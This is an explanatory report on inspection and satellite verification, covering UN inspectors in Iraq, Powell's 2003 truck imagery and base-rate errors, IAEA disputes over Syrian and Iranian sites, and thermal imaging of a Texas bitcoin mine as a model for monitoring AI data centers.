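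In June 1996, Iraq declared five bases of elite troops off-limits and aimed anti-aircraft missiles at the UNSCOM helicopters above them. Ekeus settled the dispute by agreeing with Iraq on special rules for "sensitive" sites. One rule required everything at a site to freeze when inspectors arrived.

As with START I's ban on large closed trucks, the helicopter crews could spot a violation without knowing what a vehicle carried. On September 13, 1997, an Iraqi officer aboard a helicopter manhandled an inspector who was trying to photograph vehicles moving inside one of these sites, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Three days later Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, said he had reason to think Iraq had broken the freeze twice, according to remarks published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Butler had a violation to report to the Security Council, but the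 movement alone did not show what was in the vehicles.

### Why the inspectors caught the Fallujah convoy

The convoy was unusually easy to spot because the magnets were about 4.5 meters across, traveled on tank transporters, and were too numerous to move discreetly. Reactor fuel was easier to hide. During the bombing, Iraqi workers had sealed it into 55-gallon drums and moved it to a field near Tuwaitha. The United States had no idea where it was, according to Kay, and the inspectors had to persuade the Iraqis to take them to it.

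As well as the magnets' size, the inspectors' success depended on the wartime pictures, which the analyst compared with the buried shapes, and on having a team already in Iraq that could drive to Fallujah while the magnets were there. Kay had no aircraft, but the water tower served much the same purpose for a few minutes, so the inspectors' video camera was running when the trucks left.

Luck also played a large part. A better-informed commander would have kept the inspectors off the tower, and the whole convoy might have left unseen through the back exit that the analysts had missed. Five years later at the Irrigation Ministry, inspectors watched the building throughout the delay and still probably failed to get the papers.

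### The dispute over intelligence

Kay's success helped persuade intelligence agencies that inspectors were worth helping, but it did not end the distrust. American officials worried about leaks and decided in advance what their briefers could tell the UN. The briefers went first to UNSCOM in New York and then to the IAEA in Vienna, where Blix and his senior staff suspected that UNSCOM was getting more information. Kay thought the difference was small in his time but grew later. In Vienna, the briefers insisted on meeting at the US mission instead of the UN building. Kay thought this looked terrible and was pointless, since the briefers had to assume that anything they told the inspectors would leak.

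Inspectors also passed information to intelligence agencies. In 1992, Kay and others insisted to the Los Angeles Times that, apart from technicians on loan from the agencies, help went only from the agencies to the inspectors. But in 2000, Kay said he had briefed officials at an American-British facility in Bahrain after missions, on Ekeus's instructions, to get better information the next time. Inspectors could correct mistakes that no analyst would have caught from above, such as the missing exit at Fallujah. But the briefings also passed what inspectors learned inside Iraqi military bases to governments that had just been at war with Iraq.

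Iraq had complained of spying from early on. In September 1991, when Iraqi troops were holding Kay's team in a Baghdad parking lot over documents on nuclear weapons design, the inspectors reported their findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone. The UN later apologized for those reports. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz called Kay a CIA agent. Kay denied that the inspectors were spies but conceded that the line between spying and inspecting was a fine one. In July 1992, Ekeus ended the standoff at the Agriculture Ministry by sending in a team of Germans, Swiss, Swedes and Finns, with no Americans.

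On October 29, 1997, Iraq wrote that it would keep cooperating with UNSCOM only if no Americans took part in inspections, interviews or "aerial and ground surveillance", and it gave those in the country seven days to leave. The demand also threatened the U-2 flights, because the aircraft was American. According to the news agency IPS, UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had moved monitored equipment while the dispute kept inspectors away. UNSCOM's inspectors left for good in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes. For nearly four years afterward, there were no inspectors on the ground to check what satellite images showed.

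## Iraq, 2002 to 2003: truck movements misread as a clean-up

Without inspectors in the country, the United States had to judge Iraq's weapons programs from satellite pictures, intercepted messages and informants. On November 8, 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a last chance to disarm, and inspections resumed on November 27. The IAEA again inspected the nuclear sites. UNMOVIC, the UN body that had replaced UNSCOM, inspected the rest. Its head was Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA in 1991.

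The inspectors did not say in advance where they were going, so no site had the usual waiting period. But Iraq had 19 days between the resolution and the first inspection, and could guess that the inspectors would visit places they already knew. American satellites were photographing many of those places.

### The pictures in Powell's speech

In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, Powell (2003) presented the American case against Iraq on February 5, six weeks before the US-led invasion. His evidence included satellite pictures of vehicles.

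| Site and date | Timing | What the picture showed | Powell's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Musayyib, May 2002 | Six months before inspections resumed | Cargo trucks and a "decontamination vehicle" | Iraq was moving chemical weapons |
| Al-Musayyib, July 2002 | Four months before | Bulldozed ground | Iraq had removed soil that held traces of them |
| Missile site, November 10 | 17 days before | A cargo truck | Iraq was about to move missile parts |
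| Amiriyah vaccine institute, November 25 | Two days before | A caravan of trucks | Iraq was clearing the site |
| Second missile site, November 25 | Two days before | Five large cargo trucks and a mobile crane | Iraq was moving missiles |
| Taji munitions depot, first picture | Before inspections resumed | A guard post and a decontamination vehicle by a bunker | The bunker held chemical munitions |
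| Taji, December 22 | As inspectors arrived | No such vehicles or tents at two bunkers | Iraq had emptied them, perhaps after a tip-off |

Powell said analysts had seen similar "house cleaning" at close to 30 sites, and the vehicles had disappeared within days. He conceded that the United States did not know precisely what Iraq was moving. He also said the photographs were hard for him to interpret, so the council had to rely on what the analysts said the vehicles were.

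He supported the pictures with intercepted telephone calls. In one, from the day before inspections resumed, an Iraqi officer worried about a "modified vehicle" and said that his unit had "evacuated everything", which sounds damning next to a picture of trucks. Two days before the speech, however, the State Department's intelligence bureau had noted that the evidence about the vehicle pointed more toward anti-aircraft missile equipment than long-range missiles.

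### Blix's reply

Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council*, responded on February 14 but discussed only one of the cases, a munitions depot (evidently Taji) where analysts had identified trucks as chemical decontamination vehicles. He said that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected inspectors there, and that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart. The reported movement of munitions, he said, "could just as easily have been a routine activity" as an effort to remove banned weapons before an inspection.

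The gap between the pictures is a serious problem for Powell's conclusion. *Powell at U.N*, a US military news report on DVIDS, dates the first picture to before the inspectors' return, so at least 25 days separated it from the second. The pictures would look the same whether a truck left the day after the first one was taken or an hour before the inspectors arrived.

The decontamination truck may also have been missing from Powell's second picture because it was at another bunker. He said it moved among four bunkers as workers needed it, but the picture showed only two. If the truck was equally likely to be at any of the four, a picture of two would miss it half the time even if nothing had changed. Analysts may have checked the other bunkers, but Powell didn't say so.

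Blix also saw no convincing evidence of tip-offs. By then UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. Iraq's UN ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, also cited the lack of notice when he called the claim that trucks left before inspectors came "a false accusation", ReliefWeb reported. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion of a leak at Taji, but a weaker one to the pictures from November 25, since Iraq did not need to know the date of a visit to start clearing a site that inspectors were sure to visit.

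More frequent pictures might have shown when the Taji truck left. Powell complained that Iraq was blocking U-2 flights. Nine days later, Blix said UNMOVIC would start using the U-2 early the next week, followed by French Mirage aircraft, German drones and possibly a Russian plane that could see at night. He also planned to look into ways of tracking trucks on the ground.

### What the searches found

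By mid-February, UNMOVIC had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. It had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples, and the results so far matched what Iraq had declared. Some of the intelligence from governments had led inspectors to conventional weapons, which Iraq was moving around the country. Blix still had doubts about Iraq. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tons of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and he warned against concluding either that it existed or that it did not.

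After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It could not examine all of Iraq's enormous stock of conventional munitions, but it inspected the sites most likely to have held chemical ones. It investigated 11 sites where analysts had suspected shipments of chemical weapons, and searched two in depth because the signs there had seemed strongest. It found no chemical munitions at either. Documents and interviews suggested ordinary reasons for the traffic.

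The WMD Commission, which the president had asked to explain the intelligence failure, reported that the group had found no substantial chemical stockpiles and no credible signs that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons after 1991. The CIA came to much the same view in a later paper, "Iraq: No Large-Scale Chemical Warfare Efforts Since Early 1990s" (listed in Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2006).

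These findings undercut Powell's reading of Taji and Al-Musayyib, because there was no chemical stockpile to move. They are weaker evidence about the trucks at the missile sites. Iraq did have missiles that could fly farther than the UN allowed, though it had told UNMOVIC about them. Nobody has published an account of what was on each truck at the 30 or so sites, and some may have carried things that Iraq wanted to hide.

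### The tanker truck

The "decontamination vehicle" was a tanker truck of a type Iraq had used with chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Such a truck can wash away a chemical spill or carry water to put out a fire. Munitions depots need fire trucks whether their shells contain nerve agent or ordinary explosive.

American officials knew this before the speech. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) includes comments that the State Department's intelligence bureau sent Powell on January 31, 2003. The bureau warned that the vehicles were water trucks "that can have legitimate uses" and suggested calling one "a vehicle used for chemical weapon decontamination". Powell told the council, "It's a decontamination vehicle in case something goes wrong."

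By then, the same kind of truck had already helped to change the official estimate of Iraq's stockpile. In the spring of 2002, analysts saw one at Al-Musayyib, a barracks of the elite Republican Guard, parked by a small, guarded ammunition store. Cargo trucks came and went nearby. In 1997, Iraqi officials had tried to stall UN inspectors at the barracks, which made the analysts more suspicious. They reasoned in three steps:

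1. The tanker's presence suggested that the cargo trucks were carrying chemical munitions.
2. If Iraq was moving chemical munitions, it must have made new agent to fill them.
3. If it had made new agent, its stockpile must have grown.

In 2000, the intelligence agencies estimated the stockpile at 100 tons or less. In October 2002, their joint estimate was 100 to 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year". The upper figure was roughly what Iraq had held during the Gulf War. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agencies had raised the estimate largely because of the suspected shipments at Al-Musayyib and had no direct reporting of a larger stockpile. The agencies had seven informant reports of renewed production, but their own analysts did not consider those reports highly reliable.

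Each step also made the conclusion less certain. If an analyst had given each of the three steps a 70 percent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all three were right would have been about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But the agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons.

Powell's account of Al-Musayyib went further than the intelligence did. He said Iraq had used the site to ship chemical weapons for at least three years, but pictures showed possible shipments only in the spring of 2002. He also said an informant had confirmed the movement in the May picture, but the only informant report the committee received described movements between early August and early November. Powell presented the bulldozed ground as an attempt to hide chemical traces. The original imagery report had allowed for that but also noted that depots commonly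 scrape the ground to keep fires from spreading.

After the war, the US mapping agency, which had analyzed the satellite pictures, looked at Al-Musayyib again. This time it had the results of the ground search and interviews with former commanders there. It concluded that the activity was conventional maintenance and logistics.

### More pictures of the same traffic

The number of pictures was another source of error. Until 2000, American satellites and aircraft had photographed Iraq mainly to support patrols over its no-fly zones. Imagery collection on suspected weapons programs more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and a further expansion began in March 2002. That month, analysts started to notice more trucks at munitions depots. The extra pictures may account for at least part of the increase.

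Suppose trucks are at a depot one day in five, and each picture comes from a different, randomly chosen day. Five pictures in a month will show trucks about once, and 20 will show them about four times. Sightings quadruple even though the depot is no busier.

The change can look even larger than that. With five pictures in a month, the chance of seeing no trucks is 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). With 20, it is only about 1 percent. An analyst could easily see no trucks in February and four visits in March, and conclude that something had started.

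Analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of sightings by the number of pictures. One sighting in five pictures and four in 20 are both 20 percent. They therefore need to count the pictures in which nothing happened as well as the ones someone thought worth reporting.

Many analysts do not seem to have realized how much the collection had changed. One analyst who had worked on the plan to improve it told the Senate committee that constant feedback let colleagues tell new activity from new coverage. But two CIA analysts said they had not noticed any increase in collection.

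Even the right division can't help if a site has no baseline. Satellites had not regularly photographed Al-Musayyib before March 2002, because nobody had linked it to Iraq's chemical or biological programs, so analysts could not say whether the trucks were new. If satellites start photographing ten more depots like the one in the example, five times a month each, analysts will get about ten sightings a month from places where they previously had none.

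The same problem affects Powell's figure of close to 30 sites. He said the activity had "spiked" in November, but he did not say how many sites the analysts had checked or how many had trucks in other months. If they had checked 150 sites on a typical day, when a fifth had trucks, they would have seen trucks at about 30 even if no site was being cleaned up.

Amiriyah should have been an easier case, because analysts had years of pictures to compare. Powell said analysts almost never saw such a caravan there. But one analyst at the mapping agency had reviewed the older pictures and thought the traffic was routine, and several colleagues agreed. The analyst responsible for the site did a separate review and still found the traffic unusual. The agency had no procedure for settling the dispute, and nobody told Powell about it. The Senate committee concluded that the agency should have told him.

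### Bayes' rule and ordinary traffic

A picture of trucks is strong evidence of a clean-up only if trucks are rare at sites with nothing to hide. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the picture = odds before × (chance of trucks at a guilty site ÷ chance of trucks at an innocent site)

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 sites are removing banned items, so the odds that a given site is doing so are 1 to 9 before it is photographed. A satellite photographs each site once and catches trucks at 80 of those 100 sites. The table shows how the odds for a site where trucks are seen depend on the traffic at the other 900.

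| Chance of trucks at an innocent site | Guilty sites with trucks | Innocent sites with trucks | Chance that a site with trucks is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 60% | 80 | 540 | 13% |

In the top row, seeing trucks is a good reason to send inspectors quickly. The bottom row could describe a busy munitions depot or a data center with deliveries most days. There, seeing trucks raises the chance of guilt only from 10 to 13 percent.

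Analysts can easily choose the wrong row because they naturally use ordinary days as their baseline. Innocent sites may also get busier as honest hosts prepare for inspectors. If trucks appear on 2 percent of ordinary days but at 40 percent of innocent sites expecting inspectors, the correct answer is 18 percent, while an analyst using the ordinary baseline would get 82 percent. Even if trucks were rare at Amiriyah, Powell's argument would also have needed evidence about activity at harmless Iraqi sites in the last week of November.

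The answer also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. Someone who remembered Iraq's real evasions in 1991 might have started at 80 percent instead of 10. A picture of trucks at the busy depot would then add only four percentage points, bringing the analyst to 84 percent.

Several suspicious signs together can be more convincing than one, provided they are independent. Suppose a tanker, extra guards and freshly scraped ground are each four times as common at a guilty site as at an innocent one. Multiplying the three factors gives 64, which raises a 10 percent chance of guilt to 88 percent. But if innocent depots also tend to show all three signs together when they move ordinary explosives, the second and third signs add almost nothing to the first, which alone raises the chance to about 31 percent. At Al-Musayyib, the tanker and the scraped ground could both have been fire precautions.

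## Syria and Iran since 2008: sites altered while inspectors waited

American analysts had to wait until after the invasion to check what the trucks at Iraqi depots had carried. In Syria and Iran, satellites photographed crews altering suspected nuclear sites after the IAEA had asked to visit them. Inspectors later took samples at several of these sites, and some of the samples revealed things that the pictures could not.

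Syria and Iran both belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States that join it without nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material to check that it stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's requests in these cases did not set deadlines like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so inspectors waited much longer.

| Site | Date of the request | Date of the first samples | Wait |
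|---|---|---|---|
| Dair Alzour, Syria | May 2, 2008 | June 23, 2008 | 52 days |
| Three other sites in Syria | May 2, 2008 | 2024 | About 16 years |
| Parchin, Iran | February 2012 | September 2015 | About three years and seven months |
| Isfahan tunnels, Iran | February 6, 2026 | None by mid-November 2026 | More than nine months |

### Syria: containers removed after the request

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a box-shaped building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Days later, Syria demolished what remained, bulldozed the site and put up a new building over the rubble, according to the Washington Institute (2008).

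The IAEA learned from the United States only in April 2008 that the building might have been an unfinished nuclear reactor. On May 2, it asked to visit Dair Alzour and three other places that some governments had linked to it. At the end of the month, Syria agreed to the Dair Alzour visit but not the others.

Satellite pictures of the three other sites showed landscaping and the removal of large containers shortly after the request, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). The IAEA said this work might be unrelated to Dair Alzour and asked Syria to explain it.

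The timing looks suspicious, but the IAEA did not publish the dates of the pictures. If, for example, the last picture with the containers was from April 20 and the first without them was from May 10, Syria could have moved them before the letter arrived. It already had reason to expect inspectors, because US officials had briefed the press about Dair Alzour on April 24. The pictures also could not show what was inside the containers.

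Syria argued that the three sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, so it owed no further information (IAEA 2010). The IAEA replied that its inspection agreements make no exception for military sites. It repeatedly offered managed access, but Syria kept the inspectors out.

At Dair Alzour, the IAEA had trouble finding pictures of the clean-up. The first commercial image it could get was taken on October 24, 2007, 48 days after the bombing, and by then Syria had cleared and leveled the site. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the lack of commercial pictures from those weeks "regrettable and indeed baffling", according to Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate*. Some governments gave the IAEA their own pictures, but it needed their permission to show the pictures to Syria. David Kay had faced the same problem in Iraq in 1991.

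The inspectors who reached Dair Alzour in June 2008 still found useful evidence. They saw pumps that could have cooled a reactor of the suspected size, and enough electrical capacity to run them. Syria said the building could not have been a reactor because the area lacked reliable electricity and treated water. The inspectors' samples also contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles, which Syria said must have come from the Israeli missiles. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, SpaceWar reported.

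Syria finally let the IAEA take samples at the three other sites in 2024, a few months before the fall of President Bashar al-Assad. Samples from one site contained many processed uranium particles. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Syria's new government said it had no information that could explain the particles, and allowed more sampling in June 2025, according to L'Orient Today.

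Some traces of uranium therefore remained after sixteen years of waiting. But the particles don't prove that the containers held uranium, or even that the particles and containers came from the same site. The IAEA's 2008 report described the containers and the landscaping at the three sites together, without identifying the site in each picture.

### Parchin: a renovated building and a missing cylinder

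The dispute at Parchin, a large Iranian military complex, was over one large cylinder. Governments gave the IAEA satellite pictures and other information indicating that Iran had installed it there in 2000 and then constructed a building around it. The cylinder matched the design of a chamber that could contain an explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Weapons designers can use such a chamber for hydrodynamic tests, in which explosives compress a stand-in for a bomb's core while fast instruments measure whether the pressure is even.

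In February 2012, the IAEA asked to visit the building. Commercial satellites then recorded extensive work over the next few years, which the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes:

- Workers appeared to shroud the main building, replace or refurbish its outer walls, and replace part of its roof.
- Large amounts of liquid ran out of it.
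- Crews demolished five other buildings or structures nearby.
- They scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area.

The activity continued until shortly before the inspectors arrived. In August 2015, the IAEA reported vehicles, equipment and what appeared to be a new extension to a building, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA*. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, also saw renewed activity, which it said could be a clean-up before sampling but could also be refurbishment.

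On September 20, 2015, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, and its head of inspections entered the building. "There was no equipment in the building," the IAEA said in a statement reproduced by SIPRI (2015). They saw signs of recent renovation, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA found no explosive compounds or ingredients in its samples that would indicate such storage, and concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account. But the absence of these chemicals is weak evidence, because a renovation thorough enough to remove traces of explosive tests could also have removed traces of stored chemicals.

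At a meeting on October 14, Iran showed the IAEA an aerial photograph to dispute the old satellite pictures. The IAEA then obtained more images from several sources, including a commercial one, which also indicated a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. Satellites had taken these pictures 12 years before Iran replaced the walls and roof in 2012, so that work could not affect what they showed.

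These pictures did not show where the cylinder had gone. Workers could have taken it out through the opened roof or walls after the IAEA's request, or removed it years before, since information from governments suggested that the building had gone out of use in late 2003. The IAEA could establish only that the cylinder was not in the building on September 20, 2015. It said that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

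Satellite images have since shown another chamber at Parchin. In February 2026, Iran was reported to have built a concrete-covered cylindrical chamber at Taleghan 2, an explosives testing site there (Delrue, 2026, *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*). Large equipment like this is easiest to photograph before a roof goes over it, which may be long before anyone asks for an inspection.

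### Uranium particles that outlast a clean-up

Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths or take soil samples, and laboratories search these for microscopic particles. Uranium dust can settle into cracks and soil, where a cleaning crew may miss it. Natural uranium also decays far too slowly for a 16-year wait to matter.

Commercial satellite pictures showed crews scraping and landscaping the ground at another Iranian site, which Iran had not declared, from early November 2018. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and still found processed uranium, according to the IAEA (2021). The IAEA (2022) later reported that it had found particles of processed uranium at three of four undeclared Iranian sites. Iran had already altered the fourth so extensively that inspectors did not sample it.

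A few samples can easily miss contamination. Syria argued that the uranium finding at Dair Alzour was doubtful because one sample contained three uranium particles while four others from within 30 meters contained none. But if each sample from a contaminated site independently has a 20 percent chance of picking up at least one particle, the most likely result from five samples is that exactly one contains uranium. As with the pictures of Iraqi depots, having more samples helps. The chance of finding any uranium rises from 67 percent with five samples to about 99 percent with 20.

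Finding uranium particles at a site doesn't settle how they got there. At Parchin, the laboratories found two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, and the IAEA judged this too few to show a connection with nuclear material. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, writes in *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016) that US officials later told The Wall Street Journal the particles probably came from past weapons work. He asked where the material had come from and where the rest of it was.

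The value of a sample also depends on who takes it. Lincoln Daily News' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* quotes Amano as saying that Iranians took some of the swipe samples there. Heinonen's memo, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2016), says the IAEA watched remotely. The IAEA said it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had kept control of them afterward. A government that takes its own samples could still choose the cleanest surfaces, unless the inspectors tell it exactly where to wipe.

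Even with these weaknesses, sampling gives inspectors a second chance if satellites miss a truck. They would not have that chance with computers, because a server leaves no residue from which a laboratory could work out which chips it contained or what programs they had run. Empty racks, cables and cooling pipes might show that a hall had held equipment, but workers can remove those too. Servers are more like the cylinder at Parchin than the uranium, because the best evidence for the cylinder came from pictures taken before it disappeared.

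### Trucks at Fordow

In June 2025, Iran was preparing for air strikes rather than inspectors. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. The enrichment plant at Fordow is an estimated 80 to 90 meters inside a mountain. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the lighter kind used in bombs, so the first question after the strikes was whether Iran had moved its enriched uranium in time.

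On June 19, a satellite photographed 16 cargo trucks on the road to the tunnel at Fordow. A day later, most of them had moved about a kilometer northwest, but other trucks and several bulldozers were near the entrance, and one truck was right beside the main tunnel. The War Zone's *Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* quotes this description from the satellite company Maxar. Many people took the pictures as evidence that Iran was removing nuclear material.

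An official at Iran's state broadcaster supported this view. According to Okaz, he said Iran had emptied all three sites beforehand so that an attack would not expose people to radiation.

The pictures better fit an effort to seal the tunnels. The Week (2025) reported that by June 20, soil covered parts of the road, trucks were carrying earth to the tunnel entrances, and machines nearby were scooping up more. OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2025) reported that David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute both thought the trucks at Fordow and Isfahan were helping to seal the tunnels. This suggested to them that the American strikes might have missed the uranium.

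The analysts could tell that the trucks carried soil because soil is moved in open trucks, and the bulldozers and a blocked road supported that conclusion. But they could not tell what was inside the mountain when the entrances were closed. Iran could have removed uranium before June 19, or during the night between the two pictures, and then sealed an empty tunnel. It could also have left the uranium inside and sealed the tunnel to protect it.

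In July 2025, a senior Israeli official told Reuters that the stockpile "was not removed" before the American strikes, according to Iran International's *Iran did not remove 60% enriched uranium from struck nuclear sites* (2025). That contradicted the Iranian official. Both governments had reasons to shape the story, since Israel would have wanted the strikes to look successful and Iran would have wanted to reassure the public about radiation. Inspectors had not been able to check either claim.

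### Eighteen containers at Isfahan

An Airbus satellite took a better-known picture of possible nuclear cargo on June 9, 2025, four days before the Israeli attack. The picture shows a convoy at a tunnel entrance near Isfahan, with 18 blue containers on a flatbed truck. The French newspaper Le Monde published it in March 2026, more than nine months later.

Experts told Le Monde that the containers were arranged in a way consistent with moving hazardous or sensitive material (Balluffier, 2026, *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025*). Some thought the containers held highly enriched uranium or other material used in making nuclear fuel. Others suggested that Iran might have been sending a signal or trying to deceive anyone watching. That is hard to rule out, because Iran knew that satellites passed overhead and could have covered the truck but didn't.

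Even analysts who agreed that the cargo was uranium disagreed about how much there was. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, put it at around 200 kilograms, according to DW (2026). Novruz (2026), in *Did Iran move uranium before strikes?*, reported an estimate of up to 540 kilograms. Spread evenly over 18 containers, these amounts come to about 11 and 30 kilograms each. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, when the war began, so the containers in the picture could have held less than half of this stockpile or all of it.

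A container's outer size gives only a rough idea of its contents. *The Uranium Containers* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, summarizes several possibilities from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, including that the truck carried an overpack, a heavy protective shell around a smaller vessel. In that case, much of what is visible in the satellite image would be packaging.

The case for uranium is still fairly strong because the IAEA already knew before the war that Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in the Isfahan tunnels. Analysts in Iraq had no comparable knowledge when they guessed that trucks at a munitions depot were carrying chemical weapons. Ynetnews (2026) reported that the experts could not confirm the contents but thought Iran had probably moved much, and possibly all, of its highly enriched uranium underground at Isfahan.

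The picture could not show whether the containers stayed there. In April 2026, Grossi said the IAEA believed a large share of the highly enriched uranium had been at Isfahan when the war began and had remained there. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief* (2026) reported that he called this "our best estimate" because inspectors had not been able to check the material or the IAEA's seals on it. An unbroken seal would be much better evidence than the picture, because it would show that nobody had opened the container since inspectors closed it.

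### Watching the tunnels without inspectors

By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons. In July, analysts could still reasonably argue that nobody had reached the uranium in the Isfahan tunnels since the strikes. To get to it, Iran would have had to clear about 20 meters of rubble or backfill, and a picture from July 9 showed no heavy machinery at any entrance, according to Iran International.

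A dig that size is much easier to catch by satellite than a truck leaving with 18 containers, which needs only a few minutes on the road. The digging could last for days and would leave piles of earth, so a satellite that missed the start could still record the work later.

On January 29, 2026, a satellite photographed six dump trucks full of soil on the road to the middle and northern tunnel entrances at Iran's Esfahan nuclear site, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026). Construction vehicles were piling more soil on one entrance, but the northernmost still appeared to be open, with vehicles nearby. Analysts could identify the soil in the trucks, but not what other vehicles might have carried through that entrance.

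On February 6, the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle activity around the tunnels and asked to inspect them and the material inside as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day but did not grant access. It repeated its earlier position that attacks and threats had made normal inspections impossible, and added that the tunnels had come under attack. Later that month, Reuters reported that Iran had buried all three tunnel entrances. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

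On March 29, two days after Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab, the IAEA saw severe damage there in commercial satellite images. It also saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr power reactor. But it could give no information on the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to its next report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had returned to Bushehr at the start of June, but not to the bombed nuclear sites.

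Iran kept closing off its uranium, collapsing tunnels and mining access points, CNN reported in June 2026, according to *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). US intelligence sources said this would make the material harder to remove or destroy and could help Iran claim that it could not reach the stockpiles. Burying the entrances could also make later removal easier to detect, because Iran would have to dig them out, but that would be little help if Iran had moved some of the uranium before closing them.

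Similar doubts surround Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex next to Natanz. In August 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into the mountain. Analysts had seen regular truck movements and work to reinforce the tunnels. L'Orient Today noted that even if the report is right, Iran may be building an enrichment plant there or just protecting equipment that survived the strikes.

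The IAEA normally wants to verify such highly enriched material every month, according to PBS, but by mid-November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months. In a confidential report on November 13, the agency again asked Iran to account for the uranium and to let inspectors return to the bombed sites. It was also "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels, but the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

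## Rockdale, Texas: the heat of a computing site seen from orbit

Pictures of the buildings and tunnel entrances at Parchin and Isfahan could not show whether any equipment inside was running. Thermal pictures can help show this at a computing site, because computers turn large amounts of electricity into heat, which their owners have to release outdoors.

In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal satellite image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Each pixel covers 3.5 meters of ground, which is fine enough to separate one block of equipment from the next. The image shows warm transformers, electrical yards and rooftop chillers (machines that cool a building and expel its heat outside). According to SatVu (2025), the heat shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

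SatVu did not name the mine, but the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns one in Rockdale that draws 700 megawatts, about as much as 300,000 homes.

SatVu described the activity in the picture as "near-real-time", but the picture was probably about two years old. The company's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, and its replacement did not launch until March 2026. The picture's age doesn't affect what it shows about the technique, but analysts would need a same-day picture during a waiting period.

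SatVu's release gives no temperatures or meter readings to check the image against, and the company has an interest in making its product sound useful. Some support comes from outside the company. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that Stanford researchers combined high-resolution thermal images with ordinary satellite pictures and public information, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operational.

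### A mine as a stand-in for an AI data center

A bitcoin mine is a building full of computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at the answer to a puzzle. The owner earns new bitcoins when a guess is right. Like an AI data center, a big mine needs transformers, cooling equipment and hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

But mining machines use chips that can do little else, and each machine works independently. An owner can switch off thousands of them without losing any work, and Texas miners often do so when electricity is expensive. A mine that looks cold from orbit may therefore have been switched off because a hot afternoon raised electricity prices.

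A hall that stayed cold all night would be more unusual at an AI data center than at a Bitcoin mine, because training a large AI model ties thousands of chips to a single job and operators try to keep them all running. Meta still had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day training run on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*), but most such stops are probably too short for a satellite to detect.

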